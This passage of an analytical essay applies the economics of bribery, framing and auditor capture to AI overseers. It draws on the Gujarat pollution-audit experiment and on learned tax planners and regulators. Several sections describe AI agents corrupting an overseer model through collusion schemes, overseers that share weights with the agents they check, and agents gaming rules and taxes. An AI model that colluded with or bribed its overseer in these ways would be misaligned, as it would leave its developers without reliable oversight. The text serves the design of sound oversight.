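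But a factory facing a fine of 40 may offer more than 20. An inspector with a rent of 250 expects to lose 25 by taking a bribe, so an offer of 30 would leave both sides better off. The rent has to exceed 400 for the inspector to refuse every bribe the factory is willing to pay. If better checking raised the chance of exposure to 20%, the rent would only have to exceed 200.

A high salary costs money even when nobody breaks the rules, whereas a reward for reports costs money only when there is something to report. Becker and Stigler considered making enforcers post a bond, which would recover some of the expense. An inspector who deposits 400 and loses it if exposed has as much at stake as one with a rent of 400, but the inspector must be able to raise the money.

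### What an AI overseer has to lose

An AI overseer has no career, but training can give it something similar. Suppose that the AI manager from the sales-data example earns 3 points more on each job than it would after its removal, and that training uses a discount factor of 0.99. Its future jobs are then worth

$$3 \times \frac{0.99}{1-0.99} = 297$$

points, which is enough to make it refuse a bribe of 20 at a 10% risk of removal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same future is worth only 27 points, and any bribe above 2.7 pays.

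If developers train the manager on one judgement at a time, its reward doesn't depend on later jobs, so the threat of losing its position won't deter it from taking bribes. Developers could instead subtract more than 200 points whenever they expose a bribe of 20 points. A court can't collect a larger fine than an inspector's savings will cover, but a training penalty has no such limit. The manager still has to encounter enough exposed bribes during training to learn from the penalty.

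Removal has even less effect on a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a solver against an auditor. They say that an agent has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. By this definition, a frozen overseer has no incentives. Removing it after a scandal cannot change its policy, and threatening to remove it affects its decisions only if its earlier training or its prompt makes it respond to such threats.

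A frozen overseer also has nothing to gain from a higher training reward. A bribe can still work if it serves an objective in its prompt or triggers a habit from training. If the agents it oversees are still learning, they can try different approaches until they find one that the overseer treats too generously. The overseer will not learn from this, so its developers have to notice the problem and change the model.

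### The costs of paying for reports

Polinsky and Shavell work out when a reward for reports makes false accusations, which they call framing, profitable. An enforcer who frames someone collects $r$ unless the authorities find out, in which case the enforcer returns the reward and pays a fine. Framing pays when

$$r > \frac{q_F f_F}{1-q_F},$$

where $q_F$ is the chance of discovery and $f_F$ is the fine for framing. If the authorities discover one false report in ten and the fine is 40, any reward above about 4.4 makes framing profitable. With the same odds and the same fine for bribery, ending bribery takes a reward of 32, so no single reward can prevent both.

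More checking can close the gap. If the authorities discover half of all false reports, even a reward of 40 no longer makes framing pay. A company may find it easier to catch an AI manager's false reports than the faults it hides, because the company can recheck the cases the manager reported, whereas a hidden fault could be anywhere in the work the manager approved.

The enforcer may also demand money not to frame someone, which Polinsky and Shavell call extortion. Suppose the inspector has a one-in-four chance of being able to frame a clean factory, with no risk of discovery. At a reward of 20, the clean factory would pay 30 to avoid a false report, just as a dirty factory would pay 30 to avoid a true one. Dumping then costs 15 on average and staying clean costs 7.5. The difference of 7.5 is too small to deter dumping, because the factory saves 10 by doing it. Without a reward, the difference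 was 10 because the inspector gained nothing by carrying out the threat, so in this case a reward meant to restore deterrence weakens it further.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that the best reward in their model is either just low enough to make framing unprofitable or just high enough to make bribery unprofitable. In one of their numerical examples, the largest possible fine is $10,000, and honest enforcement deters everyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. Uncontrolled corruption reduces that threshold to $539. The best combination of rewards and penalties, which includes a reward of $638, raises it to $935. That reward prevents framing, but offenders still pay bribes of $7,546. If enforcers have less bargaining power and fewer chances to frame people, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery then stops, but enforcers extort $9,386 from each innocent victim.

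The model also implies that the state should not punish extortion, because an enforcer who cannot extort money from an innocent person will file the false report instead, which harms that person more. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that this conclusion could change if enforcers had to work to create opportunities for framing, or if some were bluffing.

Rewards also affect how hard an enforcer looks. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied a corruptible inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. They found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. To see how, suppose that in the factory example looking costs the inspector 9 and detects any dumping half the time. A bribe of 20 makes looking worth 10, so the inspector looks. A new penalty that costs a bribed inspector 8 on average reduces the surplus from a bribe from 40 to 32. The inspector's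 half falls to 16, which makes looking worth only 8. The inspector stops looking, and the factory can dump without paying a bribe or a fine.

Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate an inspector and that society should eliminate it. Polinsky and Shavell think it may be better to tolerate some bribery, and they attribute Mookherjee and Png's conclusion to an assumption that fines have no upper limit. Mookherjee and Png also do not consider inspectors who frame innocent people, so their advice suits an AI overseer that reports hard evidence better than one that reports its own opinions.

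Polinsky and Shavell add that enforcers who earn rewards for individual cases may neglect work that helps everyone else. An AI manager that earns points for each fault it reports would have little reason to explain to the workers how to avoid faults.

### Hiding the price of a bribe

The calculations so far assume that the factory knows how large a bribe the inspector would accept. Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, show that a principal can deter crime more cheaply by varying monitors' pay at random and hiding each monitor's pay from the people under investigation.

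In the basic model, the principal dismisses a monitor it catches lying, and the criminal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the factory example, an inspector with a rent of 200 and a 10% chance of exposure will accept any bribe above 20. The factory offers just over 20, and dumping costs it 10 on average, so 200 is the lowest uniform rent that makes dumping unprofitable.

Now suppose that half the inspectors have a rent of 200 and half have none, and the factory cannot tell which are which. If it offers a token bribe, the inspectors with no rent accept and the others report it, at an average cost of $0.5 \times 40 = 20$. Every inspector would accept an offer just above 20, but that costs the factory about the same. The factory is no better off than before, even though the average rent has fallen from 200 to 100.

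A wider range of pay is cheaper still. An offer of $\tau$ saves the factory $40-\tau$ if the inspector accepts it, and the principal needs to keep the average saving down to 20. The cheapest scheme therefore makes the probability of acceptance

$$F(\tau) = \frac{20}{40-\tau}$$

for every offer from 0 to 20. Half the inspectors again have no rent, the others have rents spread between 0 and 200, and the average is about 61. No offer is better for the factory than any other.

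Ortner and Chassang compare the two-level scheme to undercover policing. In New York's Operation Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who wanted bad work approved could not tell whether an inspector would take a bribe.

Randomising inspectors' pay can backfire if inspectors already differ in ways that the criminal cannot see. For example, some may have scruples and so demand a larger bribe. If strong scruples are more common than weak ones throughout the relevant range, a uniform wage is better, because cutting some inspectors' pay enables more bribery than raising others' pay prevents. If weak scruples are more common, random pay is better.

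Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny instead of wages, partly because unequal pay for the same work may seem unfair. The smallest bribe a monitor will accept depends on its wage multiplied by the chance of exposure, so varying either one can have the same effect. For AI overseers, a company could closely audit a random half of the manager's cases and tell the manager, but not the workers, which half. The manager has to know, or it will behave the same way in every case. The scheme still works if the workers know the proportion of audited cases or learn by trial and error how often favours work on average.

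The method depends on the manager keeping the secret. Ortner and Chassang argue that bargaining cannot fully reveal a monitor's price, because a monitor who would accept a small bribe gains by pretending to require a large one. This protection could fail if the manager and the workers are copies of one model and training rewards their combined score, since they would then have no reason to hide anything from each other.

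A company could also misjudge the results, because fewer reports might mean fewer violations or more bribes. Ortner and Chassang prove that the total number of reports is not enough to tell which. They recommend comparing monitors who face different incentives under the same policy. If giving more weight to one pattern of incentives would produce more reports while the agents' behaviour stayed the same, a small move towards that pattern reduces crime.

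*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold 'em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) proposes hiding information from both parties to the bribe. The principal gives the inspector and the developer under inspection a secret random number each. If the inspector reports evidence, the principal compares the numbers and, if one is sufficiently higher, pays its holder a prize slightly larger than the stake. Each side prefers a bribe only when its own number is low. Willingness to accept a bribe therefore suggests a low number, which makes the other side more inclined to refuse and try for the prize, until no bribe is acceptable to both.

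A criminal go-between who saw both numbers could still make the bribe work, so Clausen and Stapenhurst add a third number that the principal keeps hidden from everyone. They prove that this version still deters bribes at the lowest possible average cost, which is half that of a fixed reward. With a fine of 40, the average payout would be 20 instead of 40. But half of that money goes to the party under inspection, which reduces the punishment if it has broken a rule. In an asymmetric version of the game, the inspector could receive 22.5 on average and the factory 2.5, for a total of 25.

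### Does an AI overseer have a stake?

These remedies would be unnecessary if an AI overseer had no interest in a bribe. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts human defences against collusion into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design, and governance, and proposes AI versions of each. Its counterpart to regulators and market surveillance teams is an overseer agent, which watches the other agents' messages and actions, learns to recognise suspicious coordination, and responds by, for example, limiting their activity or calling in a human. Idowu and colleagues write that overseers, unlike ordinary participants, "have no stake in the primary reward".

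Keeping an overseer out of the primary reward removes one motive for leniency, but the overseer still has a reward of its own, and the agents may be able to influence it. Similarly, a factory inspector with no stake in the factory's savings may still take a bribe for the money, which the factory can pay out of what it saves by avoiding a fine.

Suppose an overseer earns 5 points for every irregularity it correctly reports. A group of trading agents is fixing prices and would lose 40 points if the overseer reported it. The agents can also commit trivial irregularities, losing 1 point for each. Suppose they commit ten of these whenever the overseer ignores the price-fixing, and none when it reports it. If the overseer ignores the price-fixing, the agents lose 10 points instead of 40, and the overseer earns 50 points for reporting the trivial irregularities instead of 5 for reporting the price-fixing.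 If the agents and the overseer came across this arrangement, training would favour it for both, even though the overseer has no share in the trading profits.

Some overseers share weights with the agent they oversee, as DeepSeek-V4's grader does, so training the agent for its primary reward also changes the overseer. The premise is more likely to hold if the overseer's reward depends only on violations that developers have planted and the agents cannot affect. Developers can check this by holding the quality of the work constant, varying everything else the agents send, and seeing whether the overseer's reward changes.

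Idowu and colleagues themselves warn that operational agents may "manipulate or corrupt oversight systems" and that the overseers would then need oversight of their own. They also propose bounties for agents that report collusion by their peers, which raises the problem of framing again. Agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. They advise setting the bounty high enough to break up collusion but not so high that reporting becomes the most profitable activity. Their analysis is conceptual, with no experiments on where that range lies or whether it exists. No such range exists in the factory example with one-in-ten discovery.

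They also recommend separating the team that trains the agents from the people who set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and rotating overseers as some agencies rotate staff. A new human inspector has a different character and no history with the factory, but a new copy of the same model is likely to respond to the same favours as the old one. Rotation would therefore help more if the replacements came from different models or had different training.

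## Pollution auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they checked

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting plants. The researchers ran it with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

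The board is responsible for about 20,000 plants. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders, recounts that farmers sued the state in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the board. The auditor acts as an overseer of the plant because these readings can lead the board to impose penalties.

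Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. A plant that disliked its readings could hire someone else, so an auditor could win business by being known as lenient. A plant didn't need to bribe its auditor, because the ordinary fee already rewarded a favourable report.

An auditor who had agreed on the result in advance could also save money by not measuring anything. Plants outside the reform paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

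The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Rotation helped little because the next auditor also wanted the plant's business. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them only cursorily, so it had little chance of catching a false one.

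### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group with new rules and left the other 240 under the old system. Nine of the 42 audit firms active in the first year worked in both groups, as did 15 of the 34 active in the second.

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each treatment plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
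- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced. Half took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

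Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to work better together. Without re-measurement, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even if someone occasionally re-measured the results. The fixed fee also made extortion harder, because an auditor the plant could not dismiss might otherwise have demanded a large fee for not filing a bad report.

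### What happened to the reports

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. Particulate matter, a form of air pollution, had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59% did.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
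| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| Reported compliance minus re-measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between audit and re-measurement, all pollutants | −0.30 | −0.09 |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The last row is in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the re-measured readings vary. A negative gap means auditors reported too little pollution. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

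The re-measurements showed that the clustering came from false reports, not from plants spending only as much on cleaning up as they needed to pass. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some auditors had overstated a plant's pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure a very low one. At least some of the false reports therefore seem to have come from auditors who never took a measurement, not from auditors who found a violation and hid it.

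Audit firms that worked in both groups were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant. So even if better auditors joined the new scheme, that cannot explain the whole result. A stricter comparison, of the same firms' readings with re-measurements, points the same way but is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

### What happened to the pollution

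About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the treatment group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

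The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The rise was small because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. The board's penalties probably explain why, since a plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished severely even if its auditor reported honestly. When the board's own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

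A few control plants with extremely high readings also account for part of the average fall. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against a cap because those plants had long records of violations, and other samples from the same sites were also far above average.

### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. The researchers introduced the first three parts together, and 473 plants were too few to test each one separately.

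The accuracy bonus came a year later. During the first year, reported pollution at the treatment plants drifted down, probably because the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the bonus made auditors more honest, but note that they did not randomise it. New auditors may also account for some of the jump, since the number of audit firms working at treatment plants rose from 18 to 27 that year.

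Re-measurement may have made reporting more accurate on its own, though the evidence for this is weaker. After the colleges began visiting control plants, auditors reported more accurately at other control plants if a college had recently re-measured one of their clients. They may have realised that someone could now check their readings even under the old system.

Higher pay alone probably did little. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but an auditor who had measured nothing before now had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the work properly. The new job was no more profitable for a typical auditor, and it was guaranteed for only two years. The experiment is therefore a poor test of Becker and Stigler's proposal to make an enforcer's job too valuable to lose.

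The study supplies some of the causal evidence that Carpenter and Moss find missing from most claims of capture. The same auditors reported differently when the plants no longer chose and paid them and someone else checked their work. But the researchers did not observe private dealings between plants and auditors, so they cannot say how often plants asked for false readings or whether any still paid for them under the new rules. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

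The development blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than auditors whom the plant selects and pays. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. The objection is fair about the direction of the result, but the size of the effect was much harder to guess, as was the fact that plants slightly over the limit would hardly respond.

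### What regulators kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent and took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor regulators can choose who checks a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee.

J-PAL says the board adopted the tested reforms, but 3ie found that it had left out a central part. As of 2019, officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to re-measure the pollution. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". None of the officials explained why re-measurement was not among them. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented it.

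Neither organisation gives new figures on the accuracy of Gujarat's audits since 2015. The original results do not settle how accurate those audits have been, because the experiment never tested random assignment and fixed fees without re-measurement.

The pollution boards of two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but made no changes. They had no existing system of outside auditors to reform, and national rules required plants only to certify their own compliance. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in its guidance on independent verification.

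In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors to projects. An auditor's duties under the rules also include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the business behind the project. The rules forbid auditors to accept gifts or have a financial interest in the project, but leave audit fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that arises from who pays the auditors.

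The ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme for five years from March 2026. According to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, application forms for auditors will be available "soon", so it is too early to tell from the national scheme whether the Gujarat results hold elsewhere.

### The same choices for an AI overseer

The experiment studied people and firms, so it offers only an analogy for AI. But each part of it corresponds to a choice that a company could test on an AI manager like the one in the sales-data example.

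The first choice is who selects the manager. Suppose the company has five manager models and lets the Analyst pick one for each job. Even if the managers never learn, an Analyst that learns from its scores will tend to pick the most generous one. Random assignment would prevent this. To test whether being picked also makes managers more lenient, the company could train copies of the same manager under each arrangement, then have them grade the same finished analyses.

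Paying the auditors centrally corresponds to giving an AI manager a reward that the workers cannot affect. But a flat reward may improve the manager's accuracy less than a flat fee improved the auditors', because the auditors could still lose their certificates. If every decision earns the same reward, training doesn't favour accurate decisions over careless ones. The company could compare a reward that rises with the workers' satisfaction, a constant reward, and one that rises with agreement between the manager and an independent checker.

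The company could have a person or a different model regrade a random fifth of the work the manager graded, since a copy of the manager may make the same mistakes. Re-checking is easier in one respect than it was in Gujarat, where pollution could change in the days between the audit and the second measurement. An AI checker can grade exactly the record that the manager saw.

A formula that ties the manager's reward to accuracy should not let opposite errors cancel out. The Gujarat bonus averaged positive and negative differences together, so an auditor who overstated one water pollutant and understated another by the same number of standard deviations would get the same score as one who measured both correctly. An AI manager trained on such a formula could learn to give the Analyst ten points too many and the Planner ten too few. The company can prevent this by averaging the sizes of the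 errors, regardless of direction. As with Becker's fines, the penalty for an inflated score has to be larger if the company re-checks fewer decisions.

A company could also separate the effects that Duflo and colleagues could not. Four yes-or-no choices give 16 combinations, but only 12 are feasible because the company cannot reward accuracy without re-checking. It could run all 12 on the same jobs and record both the accuracy of the manager's grades and the quality of the workers' output. More accurate grades may not lead to better output, since most plants in Gujarat did not pollute less when their auditors became more honest.

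## Learned tax planners and regulators whose rules agents learn to game

People designed the new audit rules in Gujarat, but an AI overseer can learn its own rules by trying one, watching how agents respond and then trying another. If the agents are learning too, each rule change alters the behaviour the overseer is learning from.

In an early demonstration, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) at the software company Salesforce trained an AI planner to set income tax in a simulated economy. Four AI workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. A house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. A worker's reward rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with its labour. Without being told to specialise, the less skilled workers learned to sell materials and the most skilled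 learned to build.

Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of a year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it collects the tax and shares it out equally. It can see what workers own and trade but not how skilled they are. Its reward is the change in social welfare, which Zheng and colleagues mainly measured as

$$W = \text{equality} \times \text{productivity}.$$

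Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount.

The planner is the overseer here, the workers are the agents, and the principal is whoever chose the welfare measure. Because that measure counts the workers' incomes, their interests overlap with the principal's more than a polluter's do with a regulator's. The principal's interests conflict most with those of the highest earners, who pay for the redistribution.

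### Training both levels at once

The planner has to find the best tax rates given that workers will adapt to them. In symbols, it looks for

$$\max_{\tau} \; W(\tau, \pi^*(\tau)),$$

where $\tau$ is the set of tax rates and $\pi^*(\tau)$ is how the workers behave once each has learned to do as well as it can under those rates. Training a planner against workers with fixed habits would be little use, since it would never find out how they respond to a new tax.

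Training the planner and the builders together is unstable. Suppose the planner raises the top tax rate to 80%. The builders have not yet learned that extra houses are no longer worth building, so they keep building, and the planner collects plenty of revenue to redistribute. Training therefore makes the planner more likely to set high rates. Then the builders learn to stop, welfare falls, and the planner has to unlearn its preference for high rates. The builders' new habits are then wrong for whatever rate comes next. In this example, the planner wrongly learned that high rates work, even though no builder tried to mislead it.

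Zheng and colleagues stabilised training by first training the workers without taxes. In a second phase, the planner set tax rates under a cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%. The cap started low because a planner picks rates almost at random early in learning, and very high rates can teach workers that effort is never worthwhile. The planner also earned a bonus for keeping its choices varied, a technique called entropy regularisation.

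In a second version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) also phased in the penalty for working, because workers that faced the full penalty from the start could learn to do nothing. They made the planner's early choices especially random, so that workers faced a wide range of tax rates before the planner started to optimise. This planner adapts to what workers have learned but, unlike designers that anticipate agents' learning, does not calculate how its next tax rate will change what they learn.

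Later work with language models also suggests that an overseer should give agents time to adapt. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers whose model weights never change. Workers and planner learn only from the records in their prompts. The economy reached 62.3% of the best welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with years of 128 steps. Doubling the length again made no difference. The runs with 8-step years lasted only 310 steps in total, compared with 6,000, so the workers' lack of experience may explain part of the gap.

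### What the planner achieved

Zheng and colleagues compared their planner with three alternatives: no tax, the 2018 US federal schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula sets the tax rate on an extra coin at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}.$$

$G(z)$ is the weight that the planner puts on the welfare of people earning more than $z$, and $a(z)$ depends on how many people earn about $z$ compared with how many earn more. The elasticity $e$ measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. A higher elasticity means a lower tax rate, because a tax then discourages work more.

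In the 2020 experiments, the AI planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and reduced productivity by 11%, a gain of roughly 31% in their product.

The 2021 version first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. In an economy where 100 workers each choose once how much to work, the AI planner chose almost the same tax schedule as the formula. In the building economy with four workers, it beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on a measure that gives more weight to poorer workers' utility. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

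The formula did worse in the building economy partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. When the rate on high incomes rose, the best builder bought fewer materials, and the poorer workers who supplied them lost income. A standard statistical estimate put the elasticity at about 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues found that the formula produced the most welfare at about 3. They used that value in their comparison, so a poor estimate alone does not explain the formula's worse result.

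The first version also tested people, who played a simplified game for real money, with no trading. A fixed tax schedule taken from the AI experiments did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better than all the alternatives on a measure weighted towards poorer players. The players often blocked one another's access to materials, which the AI workers had not learned to do. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive", noting that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare measure and on people responding only in ways the simulation allows.

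### How the workers avoided tax

The workers did find one way to reduce their total tax that the planner's designers had not programmed. They alternated between high and low incomes from one tax year to the next instead of earning a steady income.

This works when the marginal tax rate falls as income rises, for example when a worker pays 50% on the first 10 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that.

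| Income in year 1 | Income in year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

The worker earns 20 coins either way but saves 4 in tax by earning them all in one year. If four workers share the tax revenue equally, each receives 1 coin less, so this worker gains 3 overall and the other three lose 1 each.

If the two rates are swapped, an agent pays 2 in tax on a steady income and 6 on an uneven one. This fits what Zheng and colleagues observed. The tax avoidance appeared under the Saez formula and the AI planner, which both charged lower rates on some higher incomes, but not under the US schedule, whose rates only rise with income.

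The tax saving is weaker evidence of strategy than it looks, because under a schedule like the one in the table, any uneven income lowers the tax bill, even if a worker builds houses in bursts for another reason. The evidence would be stronger if the same workers earned steadier incomes when trained under a schedule whose rates only rise.

Taxing each worker's average income over the two years would be a simple fix, bringing the bill back to 10 in both cases. The AI planner could not do this because it could only choose the seven rates. It still produced more welfare than the alternatives, but that comparison does not measure how much more it could have produced without tax avoidance.

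Learning households also avoided tax in *TaxAI* (2023), a larger simulated economy that supports up to 10,000 agents and is based on a standard economic model of saving and wealth. Both versions of *The AI Economist* report such avoidance, although Rawat presents it as something its smaller simulation could not reveal.

### Firms that learn where the limit is

A tax planner wants people to earn, whereas a regulator usually wants firms to avoid harmful conduct. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), Xufeng He of the PERMITFOLIO Regulation Research Institute simulated what happens when regulators write rules that software can read and test. He worries that a clearer rule, while helping honest firms comply, also makes it easier for others to find out how close to the limit they can go.

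Each simulation has 80 firms and lasts 240 periods. Firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it. They learn by Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation, and they also copy profitable competitors. In one strategy, "loophole shift", a firm tries to stay just within the limit. This costs the firm about a third as much as ordinary compliance and does more than three times the harm.

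He ran each of the five regimes 30 times, with different random seeds. In the table, "close to the limit" is the share of firms whose actual conduct was legal but within a narrow band of the limit, and "rule changes" is his index of how much the regulator changed its rules. All figures come from the last 30% of each run.

| Regime | Consumer harm | Close to the limit | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
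| Fixed, ambiguous rules | 0.175 | 0.367 | 0 |
| Fixed, machine-readable rules | 0.202 | 0.411 | 0 |
| Machine-readable rules with routine updates | 0.194 | 0.409 | 0.244 |
| Learning regulator | 0.183 | 0.382 | 3.111 |
| Random audit margins and outcome checks | 0.177 | 0.380 | 0.200 |

Making the rules machine-readable increased both harm and crowding at the limit. He separated what firms did from what the regulator could see, because a more precise measurement can make firms look more crowded even if none has moved. In the simulation, firms did move closer to the limit, but the crowding visible to the regulator rose by more, from 0.281 to 0.403.

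Routine updates reduced harm slightly but had no reliable effect on crowding. Whenever the limit moved, firms tended to settle near the new one. He warns that "faster rule revision can become part of the game" if firms learn how the regulator decides on updates.

The learning regulator also used Q-learning. Each period it could tighten or relax the limit, audit more or less, or do nothing, and its training penalised consumer harm, audit costs, visible crowding and rule changes. It reduced harm and crowding by more than routine updates did, but it changed the rules about 13 times as much. He suggests that it may have had too little training and that its objective undervalued stability.

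The last regime gave nearly the same crowding and slightly less harm with very few rule changes. It randomised the margins that decide where audits fall, so firms could not learn exactly how close to the limit was safe. It also added an outcome check that could trigger an intervention when a firm appeared to be causing harm, even if it was within the formal limit. Total auditing stayed the same.

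He then removed one part at a time, using 12 seeds for each version. Harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197 without the outcome check, but only to 0.179 without the random margins. Removing the outcome check also raised crowding more, from 0.383 to 0.397, compared with 0.389 without the random margins. Auditing a third more often was a poor substitute for the two parts, since harm was still 0.196 with both removed.

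The outcome check works well because it measures what the regulator cares about more directly than the rule does. He notes that this requires harm to be visible enough to catch. For the AI manager in the sales-data example, the equivalent would be to check whether the company's forecasts came true as well as whether each analysis met the rubric. But if the company could observe the accuracy of its forecasts quickly and reliably, it would hardly need the rubric.

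Even the best machine-readable design did not eliminate gaming. About 80% of firms still used a strategy that He classes as edge behaviour, down from 87%, and the share using loophole shift rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.6%. The old-fashioned ambiguous rules produced the least harm and the least crowding. He chose each strategy's costs and harms rather than estimating them from a real industry, so the results show that this mechanism can produce gaming, but not how common it is.

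### A regulator that sees the past

The learning regulator in He's simulation responded to fairly recent behaviour. Real regulators often act on old information, and Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what that delay does on its own. Igor Itkin, an independent researcher, started with a model in which a share $x$ of a population behaves in a way the regulator wants to suppress, which he calls radical. The share changes according to

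$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[a - C\,p\big(x(t-\Delta)\big)\right],$$

where $a$ is what an agent gains from radical behaviour, $C$ is the cost of punishment, and $p$ is the chance of punishment. The regulator sets $p$ according to the share it saw $\Delta$ ago.

With no delay, the population settles at a share $x^*$ where the expected punishment just cancels the gain. With a delay, agents can profit from misbehaving while the regulator still sees the earlier calm, and by the time punishment arrives many have already stopped. Itkin proved that the balance breaks down into repeated cycles once the delay exceeds

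$$\Delta_c = \frac{\pi}{2C\,x^*(1-x^*)\,p'(x^*)},$$

where $p'(x^*)$ is how sharply punishment rises with the observed share. In his numerical example, with $a=2$, $C=7$ and a steep response, the critical delay is about 0.47 units of time. A regulator that responds twice as sharply at the same balance point can tolerate only half the delay.

He then simulated 240 agents on a network, running each condition 50 times. He labelled a run "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at some point in its second half. At a delay of 20 steps, this happened in 96% of runs with agents that reacted only to the latest alarm, 66% with Q-learning agents, and none with agents that ignored the alarm. The Q-learning agents were less volatile than the reactive ones because they remembered earlier punishments.

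In a final experiment, Itkin let the regulator learn as well. It chose how much force to apply, and its reward was

$$r = -x_R - 0.1u,$$

where $x_R$ is the share of radical agents and $u$ is the force. Its information was six steps old. Compared with a regulator using constant force, runaway fell from 32% of runs to 20%, while the share of runs that oscillated without running away rose from 32% to 40%. The fall in runaway amounts to 10 runs instead of 16, which could be chance. Itkin describes the result as exploratory and suggests that a regulator limited to old information may only be able to turn large swings into smaller ones.

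### Where gaming would become capture

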